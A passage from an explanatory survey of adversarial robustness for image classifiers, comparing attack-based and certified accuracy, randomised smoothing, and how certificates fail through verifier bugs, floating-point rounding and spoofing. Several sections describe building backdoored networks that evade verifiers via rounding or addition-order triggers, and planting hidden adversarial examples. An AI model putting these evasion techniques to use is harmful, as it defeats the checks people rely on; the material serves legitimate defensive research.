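| 1.5 | 29% | 6% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | not reported | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | not reported | 23.4% | 13.1% |

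The gain is large at small radii and disappears at large ones. Carlini and colleagues write that their method beats all earlier ones up to a radius of 2, but their comparison shows another method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. They suspect that when images are very noisy, the diffusion model fills in details of the wrong class.

Some of the gain came from better classifiers trained on more data. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a larger image collection reached 63.0% certified accuracy. One trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%, below the best earlier methods, but further training on denoised images raised its accuracy to 63.8%.

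Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also helped. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels. When they tested both at σ = 0.5, the classifier recognised 72.3% of the images cleaned by the denoiser trained on the full range and 60.1% of those cleaned by the other.

Removing the noise in one step also worked better than the usual step-by-step process, which adds a little new noise at each step and can add details that weren't in the original image. A later type of sampler that adds no new noise worked even better. At σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it required running the diffusion model 35 times per image instead of once.

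Later work has built on the method. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the natural images that the classifier learned from. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation from classification to other image tasks and tests how different noise levels and attacks affect them.

### Guarantees, norms and costs

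| | Certified training with a verifier | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The network itself | The network itself | The smoothed classifier |
| Guarantee | Certain, if the verifier is sound | Certain, if L is correct | Correct with a stated probability |
| Usual norm | L∞ | L2 | L2 |
| Work per certificate | Up to several minutes of search | One run of the network | 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
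| Work per prediction | One run | One run | Often 100 runs or more |

Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds are closely related. Brau and colleagues point out that if p(x) is the probability of a class under noise, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the base network. Applying the margin argument to this quantity gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues proved. Smoothing therefore gets its Lipschitz bound from the noise instead of from the layers, but this means nobody can compute the result exactly.

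Randomized smoothing takes considerable computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet certificate in 2019. The CIFAR-10 version of the diffusion method processes 825 images per second on a newer GPU, so 100,000 noisy copies of one picture take about two minutes. A Lipschitz-bounded network returns its certificate with its answer, so it is the only one of the three that suits a system that has to certify its decisions as it makes them.

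The certified accuracies of the three methods are not directly comparable, because a certificate in one norm may guarantee little in another. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224-pixel picture by a single brightness step has an L2 size of about 1.5. A smoothed ImageNet classifier with a certified L2 radius of 0.5 therefore has no guarantee against that invisible change. The same certificate covers changing a single colour value by almost half the brightness scale, but an L∞ certificate for 8/255 does not cover that change.

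## How large the gap is, and what it is made of

When accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are measured on the same network, with the same dataset, norm and perturbation budget, the difference between them is the share of images whose robustness is still unknown. If the two figures come from different networks, the difference also includes any accuracy the designers gave up to make one network's robustness provable.

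### Current scores

These are some of the strongest published results. An asterisk marks extra training data, a dagger marks certificates that hold only with a stated probability, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Data and budget | Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | Adversarial training | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% (500 images) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
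| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Attack-tested record* | – | 74% | – |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% (500 images) |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser† | – | – | 63.8% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, L∞ 1/255 | Adversarial training | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% (500 images) |
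| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, L∞ 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.17% | 17.87% | 13.96% |
| ImageNet, L2 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser*† | – | – | 71.1% |

The figures for AD-CERT and SortNet come from Melis and colleagues, and those for CC-Dist and adversarial training come from De Palma. Carlini and colleagues published the denoiser results in 2022.

Brau and colleagues report the record of 74% accuracy under attack without stating the norm or perturbation budget, which are usually L∞ and 8/255. The designers of the record-setting network trained it on 300 million images from a diffusion model, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The trend they fitted to their results levels off near 90% accuracy under attack, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

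The table has no accuracy under attack for L2, and results for different norms are easy to mix up. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) say that their randomised defence, HyCAS, narrows the gap between certified and empirical robustness. But their certificates are for L2 and their strong attacks are for L∞, so subtracting one accuracy from the other would not measure that gap.

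At an L2 radius of 0.5, HyCAS has a reported certified accuracy of 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.6% on ImageNet, both below the denoiser results from 2022. Its proof also has a problem. Each HyCAS block can at most double the size of a change, and Dhar and colleagues state that a stack of blocks also at most doubles it. In general the factors multiply, so two blocks can quadruple a change and ten can enlarge it 1,024 times. If the true factor is larger than two, the certified radii are too large, so the table omits HyCAS.

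### One network or two

AD-CERT and CC-Dist both train a certifiable student with the help of an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture. The gap between the teacher's accuracy under attack and the student's certified accuracy can therefore be split into the drop in accuracy under attack from teacher to student and the share of images on which AutoAttack failed to fool the student but the verifier could not prove it robust. The last two columns are in percentage points.

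| Data and budget | Method | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified | Drop from teacher to student | Undecided for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 73.26% | 70.71% | 64.60% | 2.55 | 6.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 41.62% | 36.80% | 35.52% | 4.82 | 1.28 |
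| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.02 | 2.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 34.17% | 32.30% | 27.88% | 1.87 | 4.42 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 25.34% | 17.87% | 13.96% | 7.47 | 3.91 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | AD-CERT | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% | −0.81 | 0.66 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, most of the gap comes from making the network provable. At the smaller budgets on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, undecided images account for nearly half of the gap or more.

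The 74% record is 38 points above AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255. Undecided images account for less than one of those points, and the difference between the student and its teacher accounts for about five. The other 32 separate the teacher from the record network, neither of which has a useful certificate. Those 32 points mostly reflect data, computation and network design, though provability contributes indirectly because verifiers handle large networks poorly. Generated images also improve certified networks, but the largest gain Brau and colleagues mention is 8 points.

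Clean accuracy shows more clearly how much accuracy is lost in exchange for provability, because it can be measured exactly. The clean accuracy of AD-CERT's student is 19.86 percentage points lower than its teacher's at 8/255 and 9.46 points lower at 2/255.

The drop in accuracy under attack is less certain, because it is the difference between two upper bounds. If a better attack lowered the accuracy of AD-CERT's teacher at 8/255 by more than about six points, the student would be more robust.

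On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the student's certified accuracy (93.98%) is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack (93.83%). If the certificates hold, the student is more robust than its teacher on this test set, and no future attack can change that. The guaranteed lead is only about 15 images in 10,000, but it shows that making a network provable doesn't always reduce its robustness.

### What leaves an image undecided

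An image stays undecided if the attack missed an adversarial example, or if the image is robust but the verifier had loose bounds or ran out of time.

The one-input network can produce both situations when PGD is run from the clean input and α-CROWN is run without branching. At ε = 0.9, PGD finds no adversarial example and α-CROWN returns "unknown". The network is robust at that budget, so the inconclusive result comes from α-CROWN's loose bound. At ε = 1, the two methods give the same results, but an adversarial example exists and PGD has missed it. Branching on the second unit resolves both cases.

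A complete verifier makes up for loose bounds by splitting the problem into more cases, so loose bounds and unfinished computation are hard to separate as causes of the gap. De Palma allowed at most ten minutes per image, and at 2/255 about 610 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images remained undecided for the CC-Dist network in the table above. Spending ten minutes on each of those would take about 100 hours, but De Palma estimated, by extrapolating from 500 images, that verifying the entire test set would take about 30 hours.

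At most about 180 images can therefore have used their full ten minutes. For the rest, the verifier either found an adversarial example that AutoAttack had missed or stopped early for some other reason. The gap comes from a weakness of the attack in the first case and of the verifier in the second, so a paper that reports only the two accuracies leaves out an important distinction.

The number of undecided images also varies between training methods, so ranking methods by certified accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy under attack. In the controlled comparison by Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist had lower certified accuracy than AD-CERT (59.80% against 65.20%) but higher accuracy under attack (69.97% against 68.38%). Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, so either network could be the more robust one. The two rankings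 also differed on TinyImageNet.

Some apparent gaps arise because accuracies were measured on different images. To save time, De Palma compared the certified accuracy of teachers and students on only the first 500 test images of each dataset. On those images the TinyImageNet student had a certified accuracy of 32.6%, slightly above its accuracy under attack on the full test set, 32.30%. If both figures came from the same images, sound certificates could not produce this result. The ImageNet student had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images and 13.96% on the full set, a far larger difference than random sampling would normally produce. The teachers' certified accuracies come from the same 500 images, so they only roughly estimate performance on the full test sets.

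### Training the same network again

Many of the differences between certified networks are below one point, and some may be due to chance. Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. A number called the random seed fixes both, so training with another seed gives a different network.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies with the training seed. They trained ten small four-layer networks on MNIST and ten on photographs of the surface of Mars, to detect frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. Training stopped at a test accuracy of 99.4% for MNIST and 84% for Mars. They then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes to try to certify each of 100 test images.

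| Data | ε (L∞) | Mean share certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars. Le and Cao compared the spread in certified robustness with the largest improvements claimed in eleven papers on the subject, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave a confidence interval. Le and Cao concluded that such improvements are probably unconvincing.

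That conclusion goes too far. The MNIST networks were not trained to be verifiable, and the budgets were about forty times smaller than the 0.3 used for certified MNIST networks. In this range, the mean share of certified images drops by about 30 percentage points for each 0.001 increase in ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001, or about 14%, in the budget that a network can provably withstand. The seed had a moderate effect on the certified distances, but a very large effect on the percentage of images certified because that percentage falls so steeply with ε.

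The Mars results have a different weakness, the small number of test images. Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the networks really differed. On Mars it was as low as 0.311, at ε = 0.0006. This implies that roughly half of the variance came from which images were used, and a larger test set would average much of that out. Even the largest spread on Mars, 11.8 points, was not significantly greater than the largest claimed improvement (p = 0.17).

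Le and Cao also counted only proofs. A seed might make a network easier to verify without making it more robust, and their experiment can't separate these two effects.

The spread between runs appears to be far smaller for networks with certified training. De Palma trained CC-Dist six times in each setting. The 95% confidence intervals for mean certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 were 64.43% ± 0.24 at 2/255 and 35.05% ± 0.50 at 8/255. These imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.2 to 0.3 points at the smaller budget and 0.5 to 0.6 at the larger one. If the methods in the eleven papers vary this little, improvements of several points are too large to be explained by variation between runs. De Palma's runs can't show that all of the methods do, since some of the papers use smoothing or Lipschitz-bounded networks.

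Recent improvements are small enough that even this modest spread matters. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.32 points higher than the CC-Dist figure it is compared with, 35.52%. That figure comes from a single run and is 0.47 points above the average of CC-Dist's six runs. Melis and colleagues report two results for AD-CERT with the same settings, 35.84% and 35.60%. A lead of 0.32 points between single runs is weak evidence that one method is better.

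Tuning adds to the problem. De Palma chose settings on the evaluation images because earlier work had done so and this kept the comparison fair. When researchers try many settings and keep the best, some of the apparent gain is luck on those images. Le and Cao rightly advise reporting confidence intervals and testing on unseen data, although their own measurements exaggerate the problem for certified training.

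### Are certificates too low or attacks too high?

For AD-CERT at 8/255 the question is worth at most 0.85 points. For adversarially trained networks it matters enormously.

If the 1.2% certified for De Palma's teacher at 2/255 were close to its true robust accuracy, AutoAttack would have missed adversarial examples for about 72% of all images. That error would be far larger than those exact verification has found on small networks with ordinary forms of adversarial training. In the MNIST experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD alone overestimated robust accuracy by 0.27 to 9.76 points. The comparison is imperfect because those networks were small and most were trained in ways that made them easier to verify, but it still suggests that most of this teacher's gap is more likely due to the verifier than to AutoAttack.

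Lipschitz certificates are also usually too low, because they are calculated as if the margin fell at the fastest allowed rate all the way to the decision boundary. In the one-input network, the margin does not fall that fast the whole way, so the certificate is only 1/3 while the true distance is 11/12. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are networks designed so that the score equals the distance to the boundary. The certificate is exact for these networks, but not generally for ordinary Lipschitz-bounded ones.

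Most of the evidence against relying on attacks comes from defences with unusual mechanisms, such as DUCAT. One DUCAT network's measured accuracy fell by half when an attack took the dummy classes into account. A wide gap is therefore a stronger reason to suspect the attack when the defence is unfamiliar than when it is plain adversarial training.

Leaderboards add their own bias. Ranking networks by accuracy under a fixed set of attacks favours robust networks, but also networks on which those attacks happen to work badly. Ranking by certified accuracy favours networks that the verifier handles well. This can place a robust network too low, but it can't make a fragile network look safe as long as the certificates are correct.

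## How a proof can be wrong, or prove too little

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the certificates are true. A certificate can be false because the verifier has a bug, or because the proof assumes exact arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers. A true certificate can be of little use if it doesn't cover the changes an attacker would make.

### Bugs in verifiers

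Anyone can expose a false certificate by finding an adversarial example in the region it covers. On hard problems, though, attacks often find nothing and most verifiers run out of time. If only one verifier then reports a proof, there is no other result to check it against. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers of VNN-COMP generally don't know the right answers in advance.

In the 2023 competition, α,β-CROWN's developers contributed 200 problems on vision transformers, and no competitor found a counterexample to any of them. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists proofs by α,β-CROWN for 79 of the problems and by Marabou for all 200. Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of an error in Gurobi, which Marabou uses for part of its search. If Gurobi wrongly reports that a search for counterexamples has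 no solution, the verifier counts this as a proof.

In *SoundnessBench* (2024), Zhou, Shen and colleagues tested verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained 26 small two-class networks on random data and planted ten adversarial examples in each, so a verifier that certifies an input with a planted example is certainly wrong.

For each such input x, they chose a point x′ near a corner of the allowed region, with every coordinate moved by at least 98% of the budget. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify x′:

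max( 0, m(x′) + 0.01 )

This loss reaches zero once the margin at x′ falls to −0.01, so training stops lowering the margin. (The printed formula uses the correct class's logit at x instead of x′, which looks like a slip.) Cross-entropy would keep increasing the wrong class's lead, and a large lead makes the planted example easier for attacks to find.

The other part of the loss is adversarial training, which removes the adversarial examples PGD can find. The two parts conflict, and training on each new perturbation tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds together. When they used only the newest perturbation, none of the planted examples stayed hidden. Without the 0.01 limit, at most 1.2 out of ten stayed hidden on average, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the limit.

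Zhou and colleagues kept only the planted examples that AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps had both missed. That left 206 of the 260, in 25 of the 26 networks. Tjeng and colleagues had warned that someone could train a network to have adversarial examples just inside the budget, and these networks show that this is possible. On those 206 inputs, accuracy under attack is 100%, although robust accuracy is zero. In the two networks where Zhou and colleagues measured it, moving a planted example by less than 0.001 usually restored the right answer.

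They gave each verifier 100 seconds per problem. These are the numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
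| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | Vision transformers (19), tanh units (10) |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | None |

(The last two verifiers do not support vision transformers.)

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average. The size of the window and the step from one window to the next are separate settings, but auto_LiRPA, a library that both verifiers use to compute bounds, treated them as equal. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect another problem with Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause.

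The pooling bug casts doubt on earlier certificates from this library for networks whose pooling windows overlap or leave gaps, but it does not undermine bound propagation as a method. It also shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence, because both may depend on the same faulty code.

Making no false claims on the benchmark is also weak evidence that a verifier is sound. PyRAT made none, but it proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, and a program that always answered "unknown" would make no false claims either. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. When a bug made a verifier discard some of its subproblems, the benchmark detected it on the four networks they used only when the discarded share reached 38% to 45%. They present this as evidence that the benchmark works, but it also means a verifier that skipped a third of its subproblems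 would have passed.

A more direct remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such verifiers exist, but Zhou and colleagues note that the technique is tied to one verifier and can't test most others.

### Proofs about exact numbers

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the format can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore has no effect, and a computer that works from left to right evaluates

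2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

as 0. In double precision, which has 53 significant digits, the answer is 1. The order of the operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 even in single precision.

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks almost always compute with rounded numbers, and the verifier itself usually does too.

Rounding errors can spoil the verifier's own calculation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021) that exploits rounding errors in the solver behind a mixed-integer verifier. The attack uses a network with a backdoor, a hidden component that changes the network's answers when triggered. In tests by Szász and colleagues, this network fooled three verifiers, including the one by Tjeng and colleagues, but not those that use only bound propagation.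 Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up can protect bound propagation against such errors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited the difference between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. They attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues had analysed, without changing any weights:

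1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just certifies it. Darkening it by a further 0.00001% makes the verifier withdraw the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed image with the lowest margin, which is barely above zero.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel to that image until rounding errors push the margin below zero.

The result is an adversarial example within the budget, although the verifier had certified that there was none. Jia and Rinard computed convolutional layers in five ways, two on ordinary processors and three on GPUs, and each had its own pattern of rounding errors. The same network therefore needs a separate search for each piece of software that runs it. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they made CROWN give wrong results as well.

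The starting images in this attack are artificial, because Jia and Rinard adjusted their brightness to place them at the edge of what the verifier would certify. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images, so the problem does not depend on that adjustment.

Jia and Rinard conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding provides no safety guarantee against malicious inputs. This is correct in the strict sense of proof, but it doesn't show how often a certificate at an ordinary perturbation budget is false.

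### Networks that behave differently when deployed

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave very differently when deployed than they would in exact arithmetic. They gave an MNIST network a unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and connected the unit to a backdoor. In double precision the unit outputs 1, and the network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly. In single precision it outputs 0, which triggers the backdoor, and accuracy falls to 0.11%.

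A verifier that works in double precision calculates that the unit outputs 1, so it never considers the case where the backdoor is active. Rounding the bounds outwards does not help, because the double-precision result is already exact. All ten verifier set-ups that Szász and colleagues tested missed the backdoor, including one in single precision with the trigger reversed.

Szász and colleagues also built triggers that depend on the order of addition. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then a very large number ω, then −ω. In that order the result is 512 and the network behaves normally. If ω comes first, each 1 added to it is lost to rounding, so the result is 0 and the backdoor is activated. Users often can't control the order, because it depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. All ten set-ups missed this backdoor too. They suspect that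 finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard in general.

The competition report describes PyRAT as sound for floating-point arithmetic, but Szász and colleagues did not test it. They argue that such claims generally mean that the verifier, despite its own rounding, correctly bounds the result the network would give in exact arithmetic. The claims don't cover every result the deployed network might produce.

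A correct proof about the exact network doesn't necessarily hold for a program that computes something else. Szász and colleagues explain what a repair would need, though they don't offer a finished one. If a deployed network always uses the same precision and order of operations, interval bounds computed in the same way will hold for it. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the rounding error within a known limit.

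### Including the rounding error in the certificate

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. He studied a Lipschitz certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own calculation has no rounding errors, but the networks it certifies run in single-precision floating point.

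On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, PGD attacks produced no image that contradicted a certificate. Most images passed the certifier's check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors could explain.

Murray then changed the MNIST network's weights to add 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtract the combined effect in the next layer. Suppose the one-input network's program similarly adds 2²⁴ to the margin and then subtracts it. The exact margin does not change, so the network is still certifiably robust up to 1/3. In single precision, however, the margin of 1 at the clean input becomes 0, and the two classes tie.

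The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and Tobler's certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. PGD found adversarial examples within that radius for 24 of the certified images. The same change to Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. These counts are lower bounds, because the attack may have missed others.

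The danger from rounding therefore depends largely on who supplies the weights. A company that trains and certifies its own network faces little risk at normal perturbation budgets, but one that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an unknown source could accept a network with a backdoor.

Murray's repair adds a term to the certifier's check. If L limits how fast the exact margin can change, the certifier now requires

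m(x) > L·ε + E

where E is a proven limit on the rounding errors at x and at every other input within ε of it. Simply increasing L would not be enough, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii.

This protection has a cost on honest networks. Murray reduced it by also running the network in double precision, which gives a better estimate of the rounding error. The figures are shares of test images certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly:

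| Data | L2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With double-precision measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

On three other datasets, the drop before the extra measurements was about 1 to 6 percentage points. The drop was largest on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the certified radius, which makes the limit on rounding error large compared with L·ε.

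The repair also relies on assumptions. A proof assistant checked Murray's mathematics, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has formally verified, so a bug could still produce a false certificate. The proof also assumes a standard way of rounding the result of each operation. TensorFlow breaks this assumption in single precision by replacing the very smallest numbers with zero. Murray extended the theory to cover this, but the proof assistant has not checked the extension.

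### True certificates for wrong answers

Certified accuracy counts only inputs the network classifies correctly, but when the network is in use, nobody knows the correct label. The certificate then shows only that the network gives the same answer for every input within the stated distance of the original, whether or not that answer is correct.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which exploits this weakness. It makes changes that are large in the certified norm but hard to see. These changes move the image so far into a wrong class that the defence issues a high-confidence certificate for the wrong answer. Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificate "spoofed" but acknowledge that the attack does not invalidate it.

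The one-input network also gives a wrong answer that can be certified as stable. It misclassifies x = 5 with a margin of −12.25, and the margin changes by at most 3 per unit of x, so the certificate holds up to a distance of 12.25/3, or about 4.08. At the clean input x = 0, the same argument certifies the right answer only up to a distance of 1/3. A system that placed more trust in answers with larger certified distances would therefore favor the wrong answer over the right one.

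The Shadow Attack therefore shows that a certificate is not a reliable sign that a label is correct. The original claim still stands, because the attacker moved the image further than the clean image's certificate covers.

### Changes that the norm does not describe

A certificate covers changes within one budget in one norm, so it can exclude even simple movements. Suppose an MNIST image contains a white vertical stroke 20 pixels tall. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel turns 20 black pixels white and 20 white pixels black, a change of 1 in L∞ and √40, or about 6.3, in L2. People still read the same digit, but the change is more than three times the L∞ budget of 0.3 that researchers commonly certify on MNIST.

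Certificates also cover only the neighbourhoods of the inputs that the verifier checked. A certified accuracy of 90% on test images suggests that about 90% of similar new images would be certifiable and correctly classified, but proving this for a particular new image requires running the verifier on it. The percentage may not apply to pictures from a different camera, because they may differ too much from the test images.

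A region can also be too large if it contains inputs that belong to another class. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, looked for such inputs among the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found. In one case, a network changed its answer from 0 to 6 for an altered digit that does look like a 6. They classified such counterexamples as false positives because the new answers were reasonable.

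In a manual check of the results for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, 79 of the 695 counterexamples (11.4%) were false positives. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts.) A change of at most 0.03 per pixel cannot turn a clear 0 into a 6, so many of these digits were probably ambiguous to begin with. For one CIFAR-10 network, the share of false positives was about 5.7%.

The same ambiguity affects certificates, although Afzal and colleagues studied only counterexamples. If a verifier certified the ambiguous digit as a 0, the proof would show that the network also classifies the version that looks like a 6 as a 0. The certificate would be true and would count toward certified accuracy. Certified training can reward this kind of error, as it did when it moved x = 1 into the same class as x = 0 in the one-input network. A better verifier would not correct the error, because it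 comes from the budget and label chosen for that image.

Afzal and colleagues propose accepting any label that at least three of nine other MNIST classifiers give to the original image. They report that this rule reduced false positives to 3.22%. But the specification then depends on the accuracy of those classifiers. In 57 of the 695 cases checked manually, they were wrong about whether the counterexample was genuine.

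### Attacking a certified network

An attack on the running network uses the same arithmetic as the deployed system, so it doesn't need a model of that arithmetic. PGD found Murray's 24 false MNIST certificates this way, even though the certifier that issued them had a machine-checked proof. A successful attack inside a certified region shows that the certificate is false, whether the cause is a bug, rounding or a mistake in describing the network to the verifier. Attacks can also test shifts and other changes that the certificate doesn't cover.

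The attack has to run on the system as deployed. One of the networks built by Szász and colleagues has a backdoor that depends on the order in which numbers are added. Its accuracy was 98.11% when PyTorch, a widely used library, processed ten images at a time on a GPU, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time on the same kind of hardware. Someone who tested only batches of ten would have missed the backdoor, although in this case all ten verifier set-ups detected it.

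Testing can still miss the conditions that trigger a fault. Szász and colleagues ran the network with the hardest order-based trigger in eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size. The network behaved normally in all eight, so no attack in those settings could have exposed the backdoor that every verifier had missed.

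## What a safety claim should report

A developer who claims that a network is robust has good reason to run both attacks and proofs, because attacks can expose false certificates and proofs can determine whether adversarial examples exist for images on which attacks found none. The usual objections to adding proofs are that they take too much computation, that provable networks are less accurate, and that a proof covers only a narrow range of attacks.

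### The case for running both

Goodfellow and Papernot argued for verification in 2017, when most evidence about robustness came from attacks. They wrote that an engineer can test a system or verify it, either on natural inputs alone or also on inputs crafted by an attacker. Machine learning researchers had mostly tested on natural inputs. Statistical learning theory provides an error rate that a classifier is unlikely to exceed on such inputs, but this bound is often too conservative for engineers to use. Security requires verification on crafted inputs, but they admitted that "so far we only know how to test".

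They did not dismiss testing, because networks in 2017 were so easy to break that attacks were enough to expose their flaws. But they expected this to change as defences improved. In an extreme example, strong attacks missed the adversarial examples planted in the SoundnessBench networks.

In the same essay, Goodfellow and Papernot overstated what an attack can show. They introduced CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and wrote that high accuracy against one of these attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". Using a shared library rules out a bug in the researcher's own code as the reason an attack failed, but a correctly written attack can still miss adversarial examples, as AutoAttack did on the DUCAT networks.

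A verifier provides the lower bound that attacks cannot. If it finds a counterexample for an image that the attack failed to break, it also shows that the attack was too weak.

### Computing time

Exact verification can take far more computation than an attack, as it did in the UG100 experiments, but developers can limit how much they use. They only need to run the verifier on images that the network classifies correctly and that the attacks fail on, and a time limit per image caps the total. If 600 images remain and each gets ten minutes, the work takes at most 100 hours on one machine. The verification competition allows much less time, and Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a benchmark with 100 problems and 3.6 minutes for each. An image that runs out of time counts as undecided, so a short limit widens the final range but doesn't make it wrong. Developers can also verify a random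 sample of the test set. With 500 images, sampling error is at most about 4.4 percentage points either way.

The objection holds for networks that the verifier can hardly certify, such as De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. A trial on 50 images would reveal such a network with little computation, because a verifier that can certify one image in ten has only a 0.5% chance of certifying none of them. If it certifies none, the developer can stop and report that the claim rests on attacks alone.

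### Lost accuracy

Certified training can reduce a network's accuracy, but developers may choose it because it makes more certificates possible. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AD-CERT's certifiable student has a clean accuracy 19.86 points lower than its adversarially trained teacher. Running a verifier does not reduce accuracy, because it does not change the network.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers alter a share q of all inputs, picked at random, and always find an adversarial example if one exists within the budget. On unaltered inputs, the teacher is right 19.86 points more often. On altered inputs, the student is right at most 36.69% of the time, its accuracy under AutoAttack. The teacher's robust accuracy is unknown and could in principle be zero. Even then, the student gives more right answers overall only if

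36.69 · q > 19.86 · (1 − q)

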